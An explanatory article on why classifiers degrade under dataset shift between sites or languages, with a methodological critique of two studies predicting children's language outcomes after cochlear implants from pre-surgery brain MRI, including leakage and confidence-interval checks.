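# Why classifiers trained at one site or in one language fail on new populations

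## What can change between training and use

A classifier is a program that assigns a label to an input, such as "cancer" or "no cancer" to a tissue image, or "harmful" or "harmless" to a message. Developers usually build one by machine learning, which means they collect labeled inputs and adjust the program's internal numbers until its answers fit the labels. The source is the population these examples come from, and the target is the population on which the classifier is later used. The target may speak another language or come from a hospital with different scanners and patients. Classifiers often make more mistakes on the target than their developers measured on the source. Researchers call the difference between source and target data dataset shift or distribution shift. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) lists six other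 names for it.

Differences between sites have been a problem almost since computer diagnosis began. *A Mathematical Approach to Medical Diagnosis* (Warner, Toronto and colleagues, 1961) described a program that used conditional probabilities to turn a patient's signs, symptoms and electrocardiogram into a probability for each congenital heart disease. When Toronto, Veasy and Warner compared the program with three physicians in 1963, they first defined the population to which its statistics applied as patients referred to one laboratory at the Latter-day Saints Hospital. Using data from three sites, Bruce and Yarnall later found that such probabilities did not carry over from one site to another, which they attributed to differences in how often each sign accompanied each disease.

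### Two ways to write one distribution

Write x for the input and y for the label. A classifier maps x to a score, and a cut-off turns the score into a decision. Each site has its own joint distribution p(x, y), which gives the frequency of every combination of input and label there. Probability theory allows two ways of splitting it:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y)

The joint distribution of inputs x and labels y can be factored as p(x)p(y|x) or as p(y)p(x|y). In the first product, p(x) is how common each input is, and p(y|x) is the probability of each label given the input. In the second, p(y) is how common each class is, which for a disease is its prevalence, and p(x|y) is the distribution of inputs within a class. Each standard type of shift changes one factor and leaves the other factor in the same product unchanged.

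Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes while the probability of each label given the input, p(y|x), stays the same. The online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, in its chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift*, gives the example of a program that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to sort cartoons. Cartoon cats are still cats, but nothing in the training data looked like them. The shift would do no harm if the classifier had learned p(y|x) correctly for every possible input. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, give two reasons why it does harm in practice. A model that is too simple learns dependencies that hold only for the training data's mix of inputs, and no model is guaranteed to work on kinds of input that the training data never contained.

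In label shift, p(y) changes while p(x|y) stays the same. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) uses the example of a cough during an epidemic. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 80% of patients with pneumonia cough, as do 10% of other patients. If 1% of patients have pneumonia, a patient who coughs has a 7.5% probability of having it. If an outbreak raises the share of patients with pneumonia to 10%, that probability rises to 47%, even though pneumonia produces the same symptoms as before.

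Concept shift is a change in the relation between input and label. Moreno-Torres and colleagues define it as a change in p(y|x) with p(x) fixed or, when the joint distribution is factored the other way, a change in p(x|y) with p(y) fixed. The textbook's everyday example is that the same soft drink has different names in different parts of the United States. *A Diagnostic Framework for Annotation Shift in Cross-Domain Machine Learning* (Ianatchkova, 2026) gives an example in which two hospitals set different thresholds for moving a borderline image into a more severe grade, so the same joint gets a different label at each hospital.

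In the cough example, p(y|x) also changed, so anyone who looked only at that factor would have diagnosed concept shift. Moreno-Torres and colleagues avoid this overlap by asking whether the inputs cause the label or the label causes the inputs. They treat a cardholder's behaviour as the cause of the label "fraud", so the left-hand split applies and covariate shift is possible. A disease causes its symptoms, so diagnosis calls for the right-hand split and label shift. As a practical test, Castro and colleagues ask whether the label would have been different if someone had digitally edited the image beforehand. A biopsy result for melanoma would stay the same, but the word "suspicious", which a dermatologist writes down after looking at the skin, might well change. One archive of skin images can therefore call for either split, depending on which label the developers train on. The test gives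 no clear answer for labels taken from radiology reports, since the radiologist may also have seen the blood results.

### Why moves between sites mix the shifts

A new hospital usually differs from the old one in several ways at once. Castro and colleagues imagine a program that outlines brain tumours, trained on research scans of mostly older patients from a strong 3-tesla magnet, then used on younger patients in clinics with conventional 1.5-tesla scanners. The images differ because the scanners produce different image quality, brains change in size and appearance with age, and tumour types occur in different proportions in younger patients. If the clinics' radiologists also followed a different convention for drawing outlines, the labels would mean something different too.

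In 2012 Moreno-Torres and colleagues set aside cases in which both factors of the joint distribution change, because they considered them rarer than other shifts and impossible to solve at the time. Their claim about rarity has held up less well than their claim about difficulty. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (Tasche, 2026) cites criticism that covariate shift or label shift alone is too narrow for common tasks, and studies a broader class of changes. In this class, the target probability of each pair (x, y) equals the source probability times a function of x alone and a function of y alone. Any such change amounts to a label shift followed by a covariate shift.

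*Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) and the survey *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) both classify a change of scanner as covariate shift. Strictly, this is correct only if the same pixels still imply the same probability of disease. If the new scanner renders healthy tissue brighter, that tissue may have the grey values that indicated disease at the source site, and p(y|x) then changes even though doctors still use the same diagnostic criteria. Castro and colleagues therefore use a separate term, acquisition shift, for changes that come from devices, settings or protocol. For labels, Ianatchkova defines annotation shift as a change in the label given to patients with the same true state. This definition is clear but hard to apply, because the true state is usually unobserved.

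### What unlabelled data cannot settle

It is hard to tell the type of shift from inputs alone, which a new site normally has long before it has labels. In the cough example, suppose that 10.7% of patients cough at the source, as the numbers above imply, and 17% at the target. A simple classifier diagnoses pneumonia in everyone who coughs.

| | Patients who cough | Patients with pneumonia | Chance of pneumonia given a cough | Patients classified correctly |
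|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 10.7% | 1% | 7.5% | 90% |
| Target, if label shift | 17% | 10% | 47% | 89% |
| Target, if covariate shift | 17% | 1.5% | 7.5% | 84% |

Both target rows fit the observed coughs perfectly. In one, the hospital faces an outbreak, and in the other, perhaps a dusty season. Data from more unlabelled patients would not show which row is correct.

In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved that even with exact knowledge of the source distribution p(x, y) and the target's p(x), an arbitrary classifier's target accuracy can be determined only under assumptions that leave a single possible p(y|x) for the target. In their example, the proportions of two bell-shaped classes in the input data change. Covariate shift and label shift both explain the new inputs but imply different error rates,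 so a method that is right under one is wrong under the other. Tasche (2023) calls the estimation of class shares ill-posed for the same reason. In the most extreme case, from *Dive into Deep Learning*, every label flips while the inputs stay the same, so the change can't be detected from the inputs.

Assumptions can make the problem solvable, as in the method of Roschewitz and colleagues, which estimates the class share at the new site, resamples the old data to match it, and tests whether the images still differ. If they do not, the method attributes the shift to prevalence. If they do, the inputs have changed, and prevalence may have changed too. The method does not consider concept shift. Identifying the type of shift matters because each remedy suits a particular type. Roschewitz and colleagues warn that a change in the images can alter a classifier's outputs much as a change in prevalence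 would, and that correcting for prevalence may then badly degrade the results. Tasche's broader class also requires outside knowledge, since without further constraints it allows more than one target distribution. That knowledge has to come from the sites' referral rules, scanner settings and labelling instructions.

### Measures of performance

Sensitivity is the proportion of positive cases that a classifier marks as positive. Specificity is the proportion of negative cases that it marks as negative. Accuracy is the proportion of all cases that it gets right, and it depends on the class share:

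accuracy = share × sensitivity + (1 − share) × specificity

Suppose a classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70% at two sites. At the first, half the people are ill, so its accuracy is 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 70% = 80%. At the second, a tenth are ill, so its accuracy is 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 70% = 72%. Of the people it marks as positive, 75% are ill at the first site but only 25% at the second, even though it is equally likely to detect a sick person or clear a healthy one at both. Accuracy can also overstate how useful a classifier is, since a program that labels everyone healthy would be 90% accurate at the second site.

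Balanced accuracy, the plain average of sensitivity and specificity, is 80% at both sites and 50% for the program that calls everyone healthy. It is the same at both sites because pure label shift doesn't change sensitivity or specificity. Lipton and colleagues prove this from the fact that a fixed classifier's output depends on the label only through the input, so if p(x|y) is the same at both sites, so is the chance of each output given the true label. Other shifts can change both sensitivity and specificity. In the covariate-shift row of the cough table, sensitivity rises from 80% to 87% and specificity falls from 90% to 84%.

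Unlike all of these figures, the AUC does not depend on the cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 is guessing. If three patients with a disease score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two without it score 0.5 and 0.2, the sick patient has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, and the AUC is 0.83. AUC stands for "area under the curve", meaning the ROC curve, which plots sensitivity against the rate of false alarms as the cut-off moves. Moreno-Torres and colleagues cite ROC analysis as the best-known attempt at a measure unaffected by class share, and add that it has caused some controversy. Class share does not affect the AUC as long as p(x|y) stays the same. The AUC drops if the target's positive cases are milder and harder to spot. A classifier with a good AUC can still have a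 badly placed cut-off, or produce probabilities that need correcting for the new class share.

### Representations

Most current classifiers of images, sound and text are neural networks. An encoder turns the input into a list of numbers, called its representation, and a small final layer turns that list into a score. Developers usually start with an encoder already trained on a large collection of data, often by self-supervision, which needs no labels. A common method trains the encoder to give similar representations to two altered copies of the same picture. Developers then train the final layer on the source's labels, and either leave the encoder unchanged (frozen) or train it on those labels too (fine-tuned). Either way, the representation is normally static, meaning that nobody adjusts it to the target once the classifier is in use.

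Roschewitz and colleagues varied the mix of scanners in sets of 250 mammography exams and ran statistical tests for a difference from the reference data. Tests on the representations detected at least 80% of the changes with every trained encoder, including self-supervised ones, whereas a test on the classifier's outputs detected 25%. The representations evidently contained information about the scanner. This suggests some caution about the claim in *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* that self-supervised representations reduce sensitivity to covariate shift because they learn features that do not vary with it. Whether the scanner information harms performance depends on how far the classifier's final layer relies on it.

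### Internal, external and leave-one-site-out tests

For an internal test, developers set aside part of the source data before training and measure performance on it. The result estimates performance on new cases collected in the same way from the same source. Even that estimate can be unrealistic, Castro and colleagues point out, because teams reuse the held-out data while refining a model, which leaks information into training. In a worse case, described in Dive into Deep Learning, a start-up developing a blood test for a disease of older men had samples from patients and recruited university students as the healthy comparison. A classifier could have separated the groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels or diet, and it would have scored well on an internal test by doing so. The textbook describes this as extreme covariate shift, but the right-hand split seems to fit better, because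 the blood of healthy people differs between the study and the clinic.

An external test uses labelled data from a site that contributed nothing to training. It measures the combined effect of every shift between the two places, and its labels let developers check p(y|x) and p(x|y) directly, which they cannot do with unlabelled inputs. The result from one external site may not hold at others. When several sites have pooled their data, developers can run a leave-one-site-out test, in which they train on all sites but one and test on the one left out, repeating this for each site. Five hospitals yield five classifiers and five results, each of which needs a confidence interval to show how much chance could have affected it. The spread among the results gives some idea of how well a classifier might perform at a sixth hospital that resembles the others.

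## Predicting speech after cochlear implants in Chicago, Melbourne and Hong Kong

A cochlear implant bypasses the damaged part of the ear and stimulates the hearing nerve directly. Many deaf children learn to speak with one, but some progress much more slowly than others, and neither age at surgery nor how much hearing remains before it reliably predicts which ones. If doctors knew in advance, they could arrange more intensive therapy for those children from the start. A research group based mainly in Hong Kong and Chicago has tried to predict this from brain scans, and in December 2025 it released two papers about the same 278 children. In one, a classifier is right about 92% of the time on children from three cities, but in the other, a classifier trained on one group of children does no better than chance on any other group.

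### The children, their scans and the label

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Spoken Language Development in Children With Cochlear Implants*, studied children who received implants between July 2009 and March 2022. The sample included 143 children from English-speaking families and 37 from Spanish-speaking families at a hospital in Chicago, 81 from English-speaking families in Melbourne, and 17 from Cantonese-speaking families in Hong Kong. The team excluded children with gross brain malformations or with conditions that themselves affect language, such as Down syndrome and autism.

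The groups differed in much besides language. Children in Melbourne had their scans at 11 months old on average, compared with 24 to 27 months in the other groups, and the brain changes a great deal between those ages. Some of Melbourne's scanners had 1.5-tesla magnets, while Chicago and Hong Kong used only 3-tesla machines. Chicago's surgeons fitted implants from three manufacturers, while the other two centres used only one. Even within Chicago, average household income was about $86,000 in the English-speaking group and $63,000 in the Spanish-speaking group.

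Every child had a magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scan before surgery. Software compared each brain with a template for the child's age and mapped the differences in shape. The researchers cut 15 horizontal slices from the middle of each map, gave each slice its child's label, and used it as a separate training example, so 278 children yielded 4,170 images. They fed the slices to seven neural networks already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They kept the pretrained layers fixed and trained only new layers added on top, so the features used to represent the brain slices had been learned from everyday photographs.

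The label was harder to standardize because each centre measured language differently. The supplement to the preprint *Forecasting Spoken Language Development in Children with Cochlear Implants Using Preimplantation MRI* (2025) describes the tests. Chicago used a battery scored from 0 to 600, which relies on parents' reports for children who hear little and on direct tests of speech recognition for those who hear more. Melbourne used vocabulary and language tests on which hearing children of the same age average 100. Hong Kong gave caregivers a questionnaire with 35 yes-or-no questions about how the child responds to sound.

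For each centre, the researchers fitted a statistical model that estimated how fast each child's score rose over time. They then split the children at the median, calling those with steeper slopes "high improvement" and the rest "low improvement". The mean scores show how much improvement these labels represented in each group, although not every child took the test at every visit.

| Group | Children | Mean age at scan | Scale of the test | Low improvers, before surgery and at 24 months | High improvers, before surgery and at 24 months |
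|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago English | 143 | 24 months | 0–600 | 72 → 170 | 79 → 289 |
| Chicago Spanish | 37 | 27 months | 0–600 | 48 → 138 | 43 → 273 |
| Melbourne English | 81 | 11 months | hearing children average 100 | 72 → 77 | 76 → 98 |
| Hong Kong Cantonese | 17 | 24 months | 0–35 | 25 → 31 | 9 → 33 |

In Chicago, high and low improvers started at about the same level, and their scores then diverged. In Melbourne, a child whose score stays the same has progressed at the pace of hearing children, so a "low improver" there may have learned a good deal. In Hong Kong, the two groups finished almost level, near the top of the scale. The high improvers had started lower and so had more room to improve, since a child who starts with 25 points out of 35 can gain at most ten. The label therefore depends mostly on a child's starting score in Hong Kong but on the final score in Chicago.

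Wang, Yuan and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that a child's rank among other children stays much the same across ages and tests, provided the tests measure the same underlying ability. But this argument is about rank in ability, and the label ranks children by improvement. In Hong Kong, the children who ranked lowest in ability before surgery ranked highest in improvement.

The median split makes about half the children in each group high improvers, so there is almost no label shift between the groups. Concept shift, a change in p(y|x), is still possible because the same brain could belong to a high improver under one test and a low improver under another. Differences in scanners and in the children's ages may also affect the images.

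### One classifier for all three centres

Wang, Yuan and colleagues first pooled all four groups, trained on 80% of the data and tested on the remaining 20%. MobileNet, the best of the seven networks, classified 86.79% of the test cases correctly from the scans alone. Adding clinical measures such as age at implantation, remaining hearing and language score before surgery raised accuracy to 92.39% and the AUC to 0.98. Clinical measures alone gave 53.57%. Older machine-learning methods, which used the scan's individual volume elements instead of slices, reached 62.14% at best.

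Predictions from scans were also accurate within each of the larger groups, at 89.56% for Chicago English, 90.62% for Melbourne and 90.81% for Chicago Spanish. The team concluded that a single accurate model for centres and languages worldwide was feasible. They also listed limited generalization across centres among the study's limitations, because both the features and the outcomes varied.

The two statements are compatible if "a single model" means one trained on data from every centre where doctors use it. Contemporary Pediatrics (2026) reported in February that the team was recruiting more centres around the world to train the model on more languages and settings, which fits that reading. But each new centre would have to scan its children, implant them, test their language for one to three years and contribute the results before the model could learn from that centre's patients.

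The pooled test used data from the same centres as the training set, so it could not show how the network would perform at a new centre. A network can do well on such a test by learning a separate rule for each hospital. Suppose a certain brain fold is large in Chicago's high improvers and small in Hong Kong's, and the two hospitals' scanners leave slightly different traces in the images. A network that detects these traces could apply the right rule at each hospital and score perfectly on the pooled test. At a fourth hospital, it would either have no rule to apply or use the rule for the hospital whose scanner leaves the most similar traces.

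Pooling also hides weak results in small groups. Hong Kong's 17 children make up 6% of the cohort. If a classifier classified 90% of the other children correctly and guessed in Hong Kong, its pooled accuracy would still be almost 88%. The researchers did not report a separate figure for Hong Kong.

### One change at a time

In the other paper, *Directed evolution algorithm drives neural prediction*, Wang, Young and Wong (2025) trained the same kind of classifier only on the English-speaking children in Chicago and tested it on the other three groups. The Spanish-speaking children differed from the training group in language but not hospital, the Melbourne children in hospital but not language, and the Hong Kong children in both.

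| | Same language | Different language |
|---|---|---|
| Same centre | Chicago English: 90.91% | Chicago Spanish: 50.27% |
| Different centre | Melbourne English: 50.95% | Hong Kong Cantonese: 50.75% |

These results cannot separate the effect of the hospital from the effect of the language, although one would normally hope to do so with such a grid. Accuracy fell by 41 percentage points when the language changed, 40 when the hospital changed, and 40 when both changed. When half the children are high improvers, accuracy cannot fall much below 50%, even if the classifier's predictions are no better than chance. Either change alone brought accuracy down to about that level, so making both could not lower it much further.

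The Chicago Spanish result is the most informative of the three because so little had changed. These children went to the same hospital and took a Spanish version of the same test battery. Differences in scanners or in the meaning of the label could explain a failure in Melbourne or Hong Kong, but they are much less likely to explain this one. Wang, Young and Wong suggest that different brain networks may support different languages. But the children were scanned before they could hear much speech in any language, so it would be surprising if family language alone eliminated the signal. Income and other family circumstances also differed.

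The classifier may also have learned details specific to the Chicago children it trained on, in which case it would have failed on almost any new children. To test that, the team would need new English-speaking children from the same Chicago hospital, such as those implanted after 2022. If accuracy stayed near 90%, the fall to 50% would be due to differences between the populations. Neither paper includes this test or a leave-one-site-out test.

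The details of the failure are odd as well. In Melbourne the classifier's sensitivity averaged 63%, with an interval from 4% to 100%, and its specificity averaged 39%, with an interval from 0% to 96%. The other two groups show the same enormous ranges. Probably some of the repeated training runs produced classifiers that called nearly every child a high improver, while others produced classifiers that called nearly every child a low improver. Both kinds score about 50% when the classes are equal, which would explain why accuracy looks so steady from run to run while everything beneath it swings. (Whether the reported intervals are credible is a separate matter.)

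One-sided answers can come from a badly placed cut-off. If a different scanner raised every child's score by the same amount, all the children could end up above the cut-off, even if the high improvers still had the highest scores. A new cut-off would then correct most of the errors. The AUC would normally reveal this, since it depends only on the ranking. But the AUCs that Wang, Young and Wong report are, in nearly every case, equal to the average of sensitivity and specificity. For Melbourne, the AUC is 0.511 and the average is 51.1%. Calculating an AUC from yes-or-no decisions instead of the underlying scores gives exactly this average, so these AUCs add no information about the ranking.

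### Fifteen slices from one child

The size of the loss depends on both the 90% at the training site and the 50% elsewhere, so both figures need checking. Using slices could inflate the 90% through what researchers call slice-level leakage. Two neighbouring slices of one brain look very similar. If some of a child's slices are in the training data and others are in the test data, a network can recognize the child and repeat the label from training without having learned anything about language.

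If a program assigned each of the 4,170 slices at random, with an 80% chance of going into training, about 96% of the children would have slices on both sides of the split. Dividing the children first and keeping each child's 15 slices together would prevent this overlap.

Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification using 2D convolutional neural networks*, trained networks to detect Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease from slices of brain scans. Splitting the data by slice instead of by person raised the measured accuracy by between 29% and 55% on four collections of scans. They then gave the people in one collection random labels, so that there was nothing to learn. Accuracy was about 96% with a split by slice, compared with the expected 50% with a split by person.

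Wang, Yuan and colleagues describe an 80/20 split of "the data" in both the journal article and the preprint, and do not say whether they divided children or slices. They acknowledge that the high performance may partly reflect the larger number of images that slicing creates. In the directed evolution paper, which Wang submitted on 1 December 2025, Wang, Young and Wong report an 80/20 split with five-fold cross-validation and also do not say whether they kept each child's slices together. If the team divided the children first in both studies, the results are free of this problem, but only the authors can confirm that.

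The published results give only indirect evidence about leakage. Leakage would produce high accuracy at the training site and chance accuracy elsewhere, but so would a real difference between populations. The gap between 87% for slices and 62% for the older methods is consistent with leakage, but also with the authors' view that deep networks are better at this task. A check in the preprint's supplement is evidence against leakage. When Wang, Yuan and colleagues took their 15 slices from the top of the brain instead of the middle, the AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.52. A network that was only recognizing children from neighbouring slices should have done so with the top slices too, unless those are much harder to tell apart. The supplement also defines accuracy as the proportion of images classified correctly, so even if the split kept each child's slices together, accuracy is measured per slice,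 not per child.

### Matching the scans from two places

Wang, Young and Wong next tried domain adaptation, which uses scans from the new group but none of its labels. They trained the network to classify the Chicago English children, with additional training objectives for representing scans from both groups similarly. A classifier that relies on features common to both groups should, in principle, also work on the new one.

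The matching hardly helped. Accuracy was 43.81% in Melbourne, 55.50% for Chicago Spanish (interval 44% to 68%) and 53.73% in Hong Kong (interval 34% to 73%). Both intervals are compatible with guessing. For the Chicago English children, accuracy fell from 91% to between 84% and 86%, which suggests that the matching removed some features that had been useful for predicting their outcomes.

But the matching did change the type of error. In Melbourne, sensitivity was now 46% and specificity 42%, with much narrower intervals than before, so the classifiers no longer gave nearly everyone the same answer. If a misplaced cut-off had been the main problem, accuracy should have recovered. It did not, which suggests that the features that separated high from low improvers in Chicago did not separate them in Melbourne. Taken at face value, the accuracy of 43.81% is slightly worse than guessing, as would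 happen if some features predicted opposite outcomes in the two cities.

The authors' explanation is that domain adaptation relies on static representations and cannot adjust to new conditions, "particularly during label shifts". By label shift they mean that the centres used different language tests, which Moreno-Torres and colleagues would call concept shift. Matching methods can also do poorly when class shares differ, but the shares here were almost the same. The explanation is plausible for Melbourne and Hong Kong, because matching images cannot reveal that one hospital scores children against hearing peers and another counts the items a caregiver ticks on a questionnaire. It is less convincing for the Spanish-speaking children in Chicago, whose test was a translation of the one in the training data. The researchers also did not vary the test while holding the scans fixed, for example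 by giving children in one city both tests, so they could not separate the effect of the label from that of the images.

### Letting guesses evolve

Wang, Young and Wong's alternative, the directed evolution model, is named after a laboratory technique in which chemists make many mutated copies of a protein, keep the ones that work best and mutate those again. The model applies the same cycle to guesses about children's labels. It receives all the labelled Chicago English scans and 80% of the new group's scans without labels. The remaining 20%, with labels, are used to test it.

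The classifier from the domain-adaptation step first predicts a label for every unlabelled scan in the new group. The program then trains further on these predictions, called pseudo-labels, as if they were real labels, which is an old method for when labelled examples are scarce. From then on, a copy of the Chicago network stays frozen while a second network adapts to the new group, and the training objectives keep it close to the frozen one.

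In the screening phase, a separate program called the policy assigns each pseudo-labelled slice a probability of staying in the training set, and a weighted coin toss decides whether it does. A classifier trains on the slices that remain, and its performance becomes the reward. If the policy keeps slices S₁ to S_K with probabilities P(S₁) to P(S_K), the log-probability of the whole selection is the sum

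log P(a) = log P(S₁) + … + log P(S_K)

where a, the "action", is the complete pattern of choices. The researchers adjust the policy after every N actions by reducing the loss

L = (1/N) Σ [ −log P(aₙ) · Rₙ − β H(aₙ) ]

Here Rₙ is the reward for action n. Reducing the first term makes highly rewarded selections more likely next time. H is the policy's entropy, which is largest when every choice is a fair coin toss, and β sets its weight. The second term makes the policy less likely to settle on one selection too early.

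The evolving phase applies the same method to the labels. The policy now decides which pseudo-labels to change (mutation), and the program also combines parts of different label sets (crossover). The program then trains a classifier on each resulting set and keeps the best few for the next round.

A single reward measures how well an entire selection of samples worked, without showing which samples were responsible. For Melbourne, 80% of the data is 972 slices. The researchers acknowledge that the model might struggle to attribute the reward to particular samples, and they rely on repetition to overcome this. Two other techniques are meant to make the search manageable. A replay buffer stores the most successful earlier selections so that the program can return to them. Continual backpropagation resets a small fraction of rarely used units to fresh starting values, because networks that train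 for a long time otherwise gradually lose the ability to learn new things.

The program also adjusts the confidence assigned to each pseudo-label. It starts from the previous confidence, adds λ times the squared difference between the current and previous confidence, and subtracts (1 − λ) times the squared difference between the previous and initial confidence. The weight λ grows when accuracy has just improved. This is meant to protect good changes and forget bad ones. As printed, though, the formula ignores the direction of a change, so a drop in confidence adds as much as an equal rise. If confidence moves from 0.6 to either 0.8 or 0.4, the first addition is 0.04λ. The squares may be an error in the paper that isn't in the code.

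### What the search achieved

Accuracy on the test data rose in all three groups, both after screening and again after the evolving phase.

| New group | Without adaptation | Domain adaptation | After screening | After evolving | Chicago English afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melbourne English | 50.95% | 43.81% | 62.71% | 70.73% | 86.88% |
| Chicago Spanish | 50.27% | 55.50% | 65.94% | 79.06% | 78.13% |
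| Hong Kong Cantonese | 50.75% | 53.73% | 80.00% | 83.13% | 64.38% |

The paper's text reports improvements over the unadapted classifier of 17 percentage points for Melbourne, 22 for Chicago Spanish and 35 for Hong Kong, but the values in its table differ by 20, 29 and 32 points. Both sets of figures show large gains, in an unexpected order. Hong Kong differed from the training group in both hospital and language, had the least comparable label and supplied the fewest scans, yet it ended with the highest accuracy. The Hong Kong label mostly reflects a low starting score, so the adapted classifier must have found something in those scans that is associated with a low starting score.

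The last column shows how well the network retained what it had learned in Chicago. The method aims to preserve that learning, and it did in the Melbourne run, but after adapting to Hong Kong, the network classified only 64% of the Chicago English cases correctly. The method therefore produces a separate classifier for each new site rather than one model that works everywhere. The Melbourne classifier also missed about half of the positive cases, with a sensitivity of 49% and a specificity of 89%.

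It is not obvious how the search could find the right labels. Pseudo-labelling can improve on its first guesses if the new data have a helpful structure. Suppose the Melbourne scans fell into two clear clusters, high improvers and low improvers, and 55% of the initial guesses in each cluster were right. A classifier too simple to reproduce the individual errors would give each cluster its majority label, and accuracy would rise to 100%. If only 45% of the guesses in each cluster were right, the same process would reverse the labels, and accuracy would drop to zero. The unlabelled scans would be identical in both cases, so they could not be used to tell which had happened.

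The Melbourne result is puzzling on this reasoning. The aligned classifier was right only 43.81% of the time there. If the initial pseudo-labels were about as accurate, refining them should have lowered accuracy, but it rose to 71%. Perhaps the pseudo-labels were more accurate on the training portion than the test result suggests. Otherwise, the reward must have supplied the missing information.

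Wang, Young and Wong say the reward depends on the performance of a classifier trained on the selected data, but they don't specify whose labels they used to measure it. Labels from Chicago would reveal little about performance in Melbourne. Pseudo-labels would reward the classifier for agreeing with its own mistakes. The true labels of the Melbourne test children would be very informative, but using them would tune the search to the test set and inflate the final accuracy. They say the new group's labels were unavailable during training, which suggests they did not use the true labels. The choice of labels still matters more than any other detail of the method, because a hospital that wanted to use it would have no true labels.

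The researchers also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed, and they report the results for Melbourne. With the reward-driven search but not the component that transfers knowledge from Chicago, accuracy in Melbourne was 67.27%, with an interval from 60% to 75% that includes the full method's 70.73%. The same network scored 51.48% on the Chicago English children, so it classified Melbourne's children fairly well but was of no use on the children whose labels it was trained on. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the search, which again raises the question of what guided it.

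The other components made smaller differences. Accuracy in Melbourne was 66.27% when the network trained from scratch and 69.48% with continual reinitialization. According to the paper, adjusting confidence raised accuracy by 5 percentage points, though the AUC rose only from 0.674 to 0.692. Wang and Wong have filed a provisional US patent application on the method.

The method is hard for a clinic to use because every site needs a batch of scans from earlier patients and a new search, and nobody can check the outcome until children have had their implants for a year or more. The existing checks are also small, since a fifth of the Hong Kong group is three or four children and a fifth of the Spanish-speaking group is seven or eight. A more convincing trial would fix the adapted classifier first, then apply it to children who receive their implants afterwards, while someone outside the team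 withholds the language scores until the predictions have been submitted.

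## How to read an accuracy figure from a new site

Wang, Young and Wong reported that their Chicago classifier was 50.75% accurate on the Hong Kong children, with a 95% confidence interval from 47.62% to 53.87%. Hong Kong contributed only 17 children, too few to estimate accuracy to within about three percentage points. The interval is therefore not good evidence that the classifier's true accuracy in Hong Kong is within about four points of guessing.

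### The binomial interval

Suppose a classifier has a true accuracy p at some hospital, so that it is right about a proportion p of all the patients who might come there. A study tests it on n of these patients, picked independently, and counts X correct answers. Each patient adds 1 to the count with probability p and 0 otherwise, which gives each patient's contribution a variance of p(1 − p). The variances of independent contributions add up, so X has variance np(1 − p), and the measured accuracy p̂ = X/n has variance p(1 − p)/n. The square root of that is the standard error, the typical distance between measured and true accuracy. In large samples p̂ follows a bell curve and lands within 1.96 standard errors of p about 95% of the time. Putting p̂ in place of the unknown p gives the textbook interval, which statisticians call the Wald interval:

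p̂ ± 1.96 √( p̂(1 − p̂) / n )

For an accuracy near 50%, the half-width comes to 98/√n percentage points. Halving it takes four times as many patients.

The Wald interval fails in small samples and near 0% or 100%. If a classifier is right about four patients out of four, the formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%, as if four patients had settled the matter. The Wilson interval avoids this by calculating the standard error from p instead of p̂. It contains every value of p that satisfies

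(p̂ − p)² ≤ z² p(1 − p) / n

with z = 1.96. This is a quadratic inequality in p, and solving it gives the two ends of the interval:

[ p̂ + z²/2n ± z √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

Four right answers out of four now give an interval from 51% to 100%.

André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) tested such formulas on realistic data in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*. They took the outputs of 19 trained models on 12 medical classification tasks, fitted a smooth distribution to each set and treated it as the truth. They then drew thousands of artificial test sets from each distribution and counted how often each type of interval contained the true value. With ten cases, the Wilson interval for accuracy contained it close to the intended 95% of the time, while the Wald interval did poorly. They also found that a classification study typically needs about 250 cases for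 an interval ten percentage points wide from end to end.

### What 17, 37 and 81 children allow

The binomial formula gives the precision that the three cochlear-implant groups could offer if the study had tested every child in them.

| Group | Children | Published interval | Published half-width | Half-width for that many children | Half-width if each slice were a separate child |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
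| Melbourne English | 81 | 49.14–52.75% | 1.8 points | 10.9 points | 2.8 points |
| Chicago Spanish | 37 | 46.78–53.76% | 3.5 points | 16.1 points | 4.2 points |
| Hong Kong Cantonese | 17 | 47.62–53.87% | 3.1 points | 23.8 points | 6.1 points |

An interval as narrow as the one published for Melbourne would require almost 3,000 children. The published intervals are too narrow even if each child's 15 brain slices are counted as separate children.

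Wang, Young and Wong do not explain how they calculated the intervals, but their figures give some clues. The accuracy of 50.75% must be an average of several results, because no single count of the 17 children or of Hong Kong's 255 slices gives that figure. The nearest values are 47.06% and 52.94% for children (8 or 9 out of 17), and 50.59% and 50.98% for slices (129 or 130 out of 255). The published sensitivity (36.67%) and specificity (63.26%) fit the accuracy only if 47% of the test cases were high improvers, which is 8 of the 17 children. All three figures match to the last decimal if five runs each classified all 255 slices, with 220 of 600 answers right for the high improvers and 427 of 675 right for the low improvers. The Melbourne figures fit the same pattern, with 40 high improvers among 81 children. So the transfer results seem to come from five runs on each whole group, although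 the paper describes a test set with 20% of the children.

After adaptation, only 20% of each group remained for testing, which in Hong Kong means three or four children. The directed evolution model's accuracy in Melbourne was 70.73%, with a published interval of 68% to 73%. But a fifth of the Melbourne group is 16 children, and 11 right out of 16 would give a Wilson interval of 44% to 86%. Six right out of eight Spanish-speaking children would give 41% to 93%, and three out of four in Hong Kong would give 30% to 95%. All three Wilson intervals include 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing. Pooling the three groups would give 20 right out of 28 and an interval of 53% to 85%, which narrowly excludes 50%.

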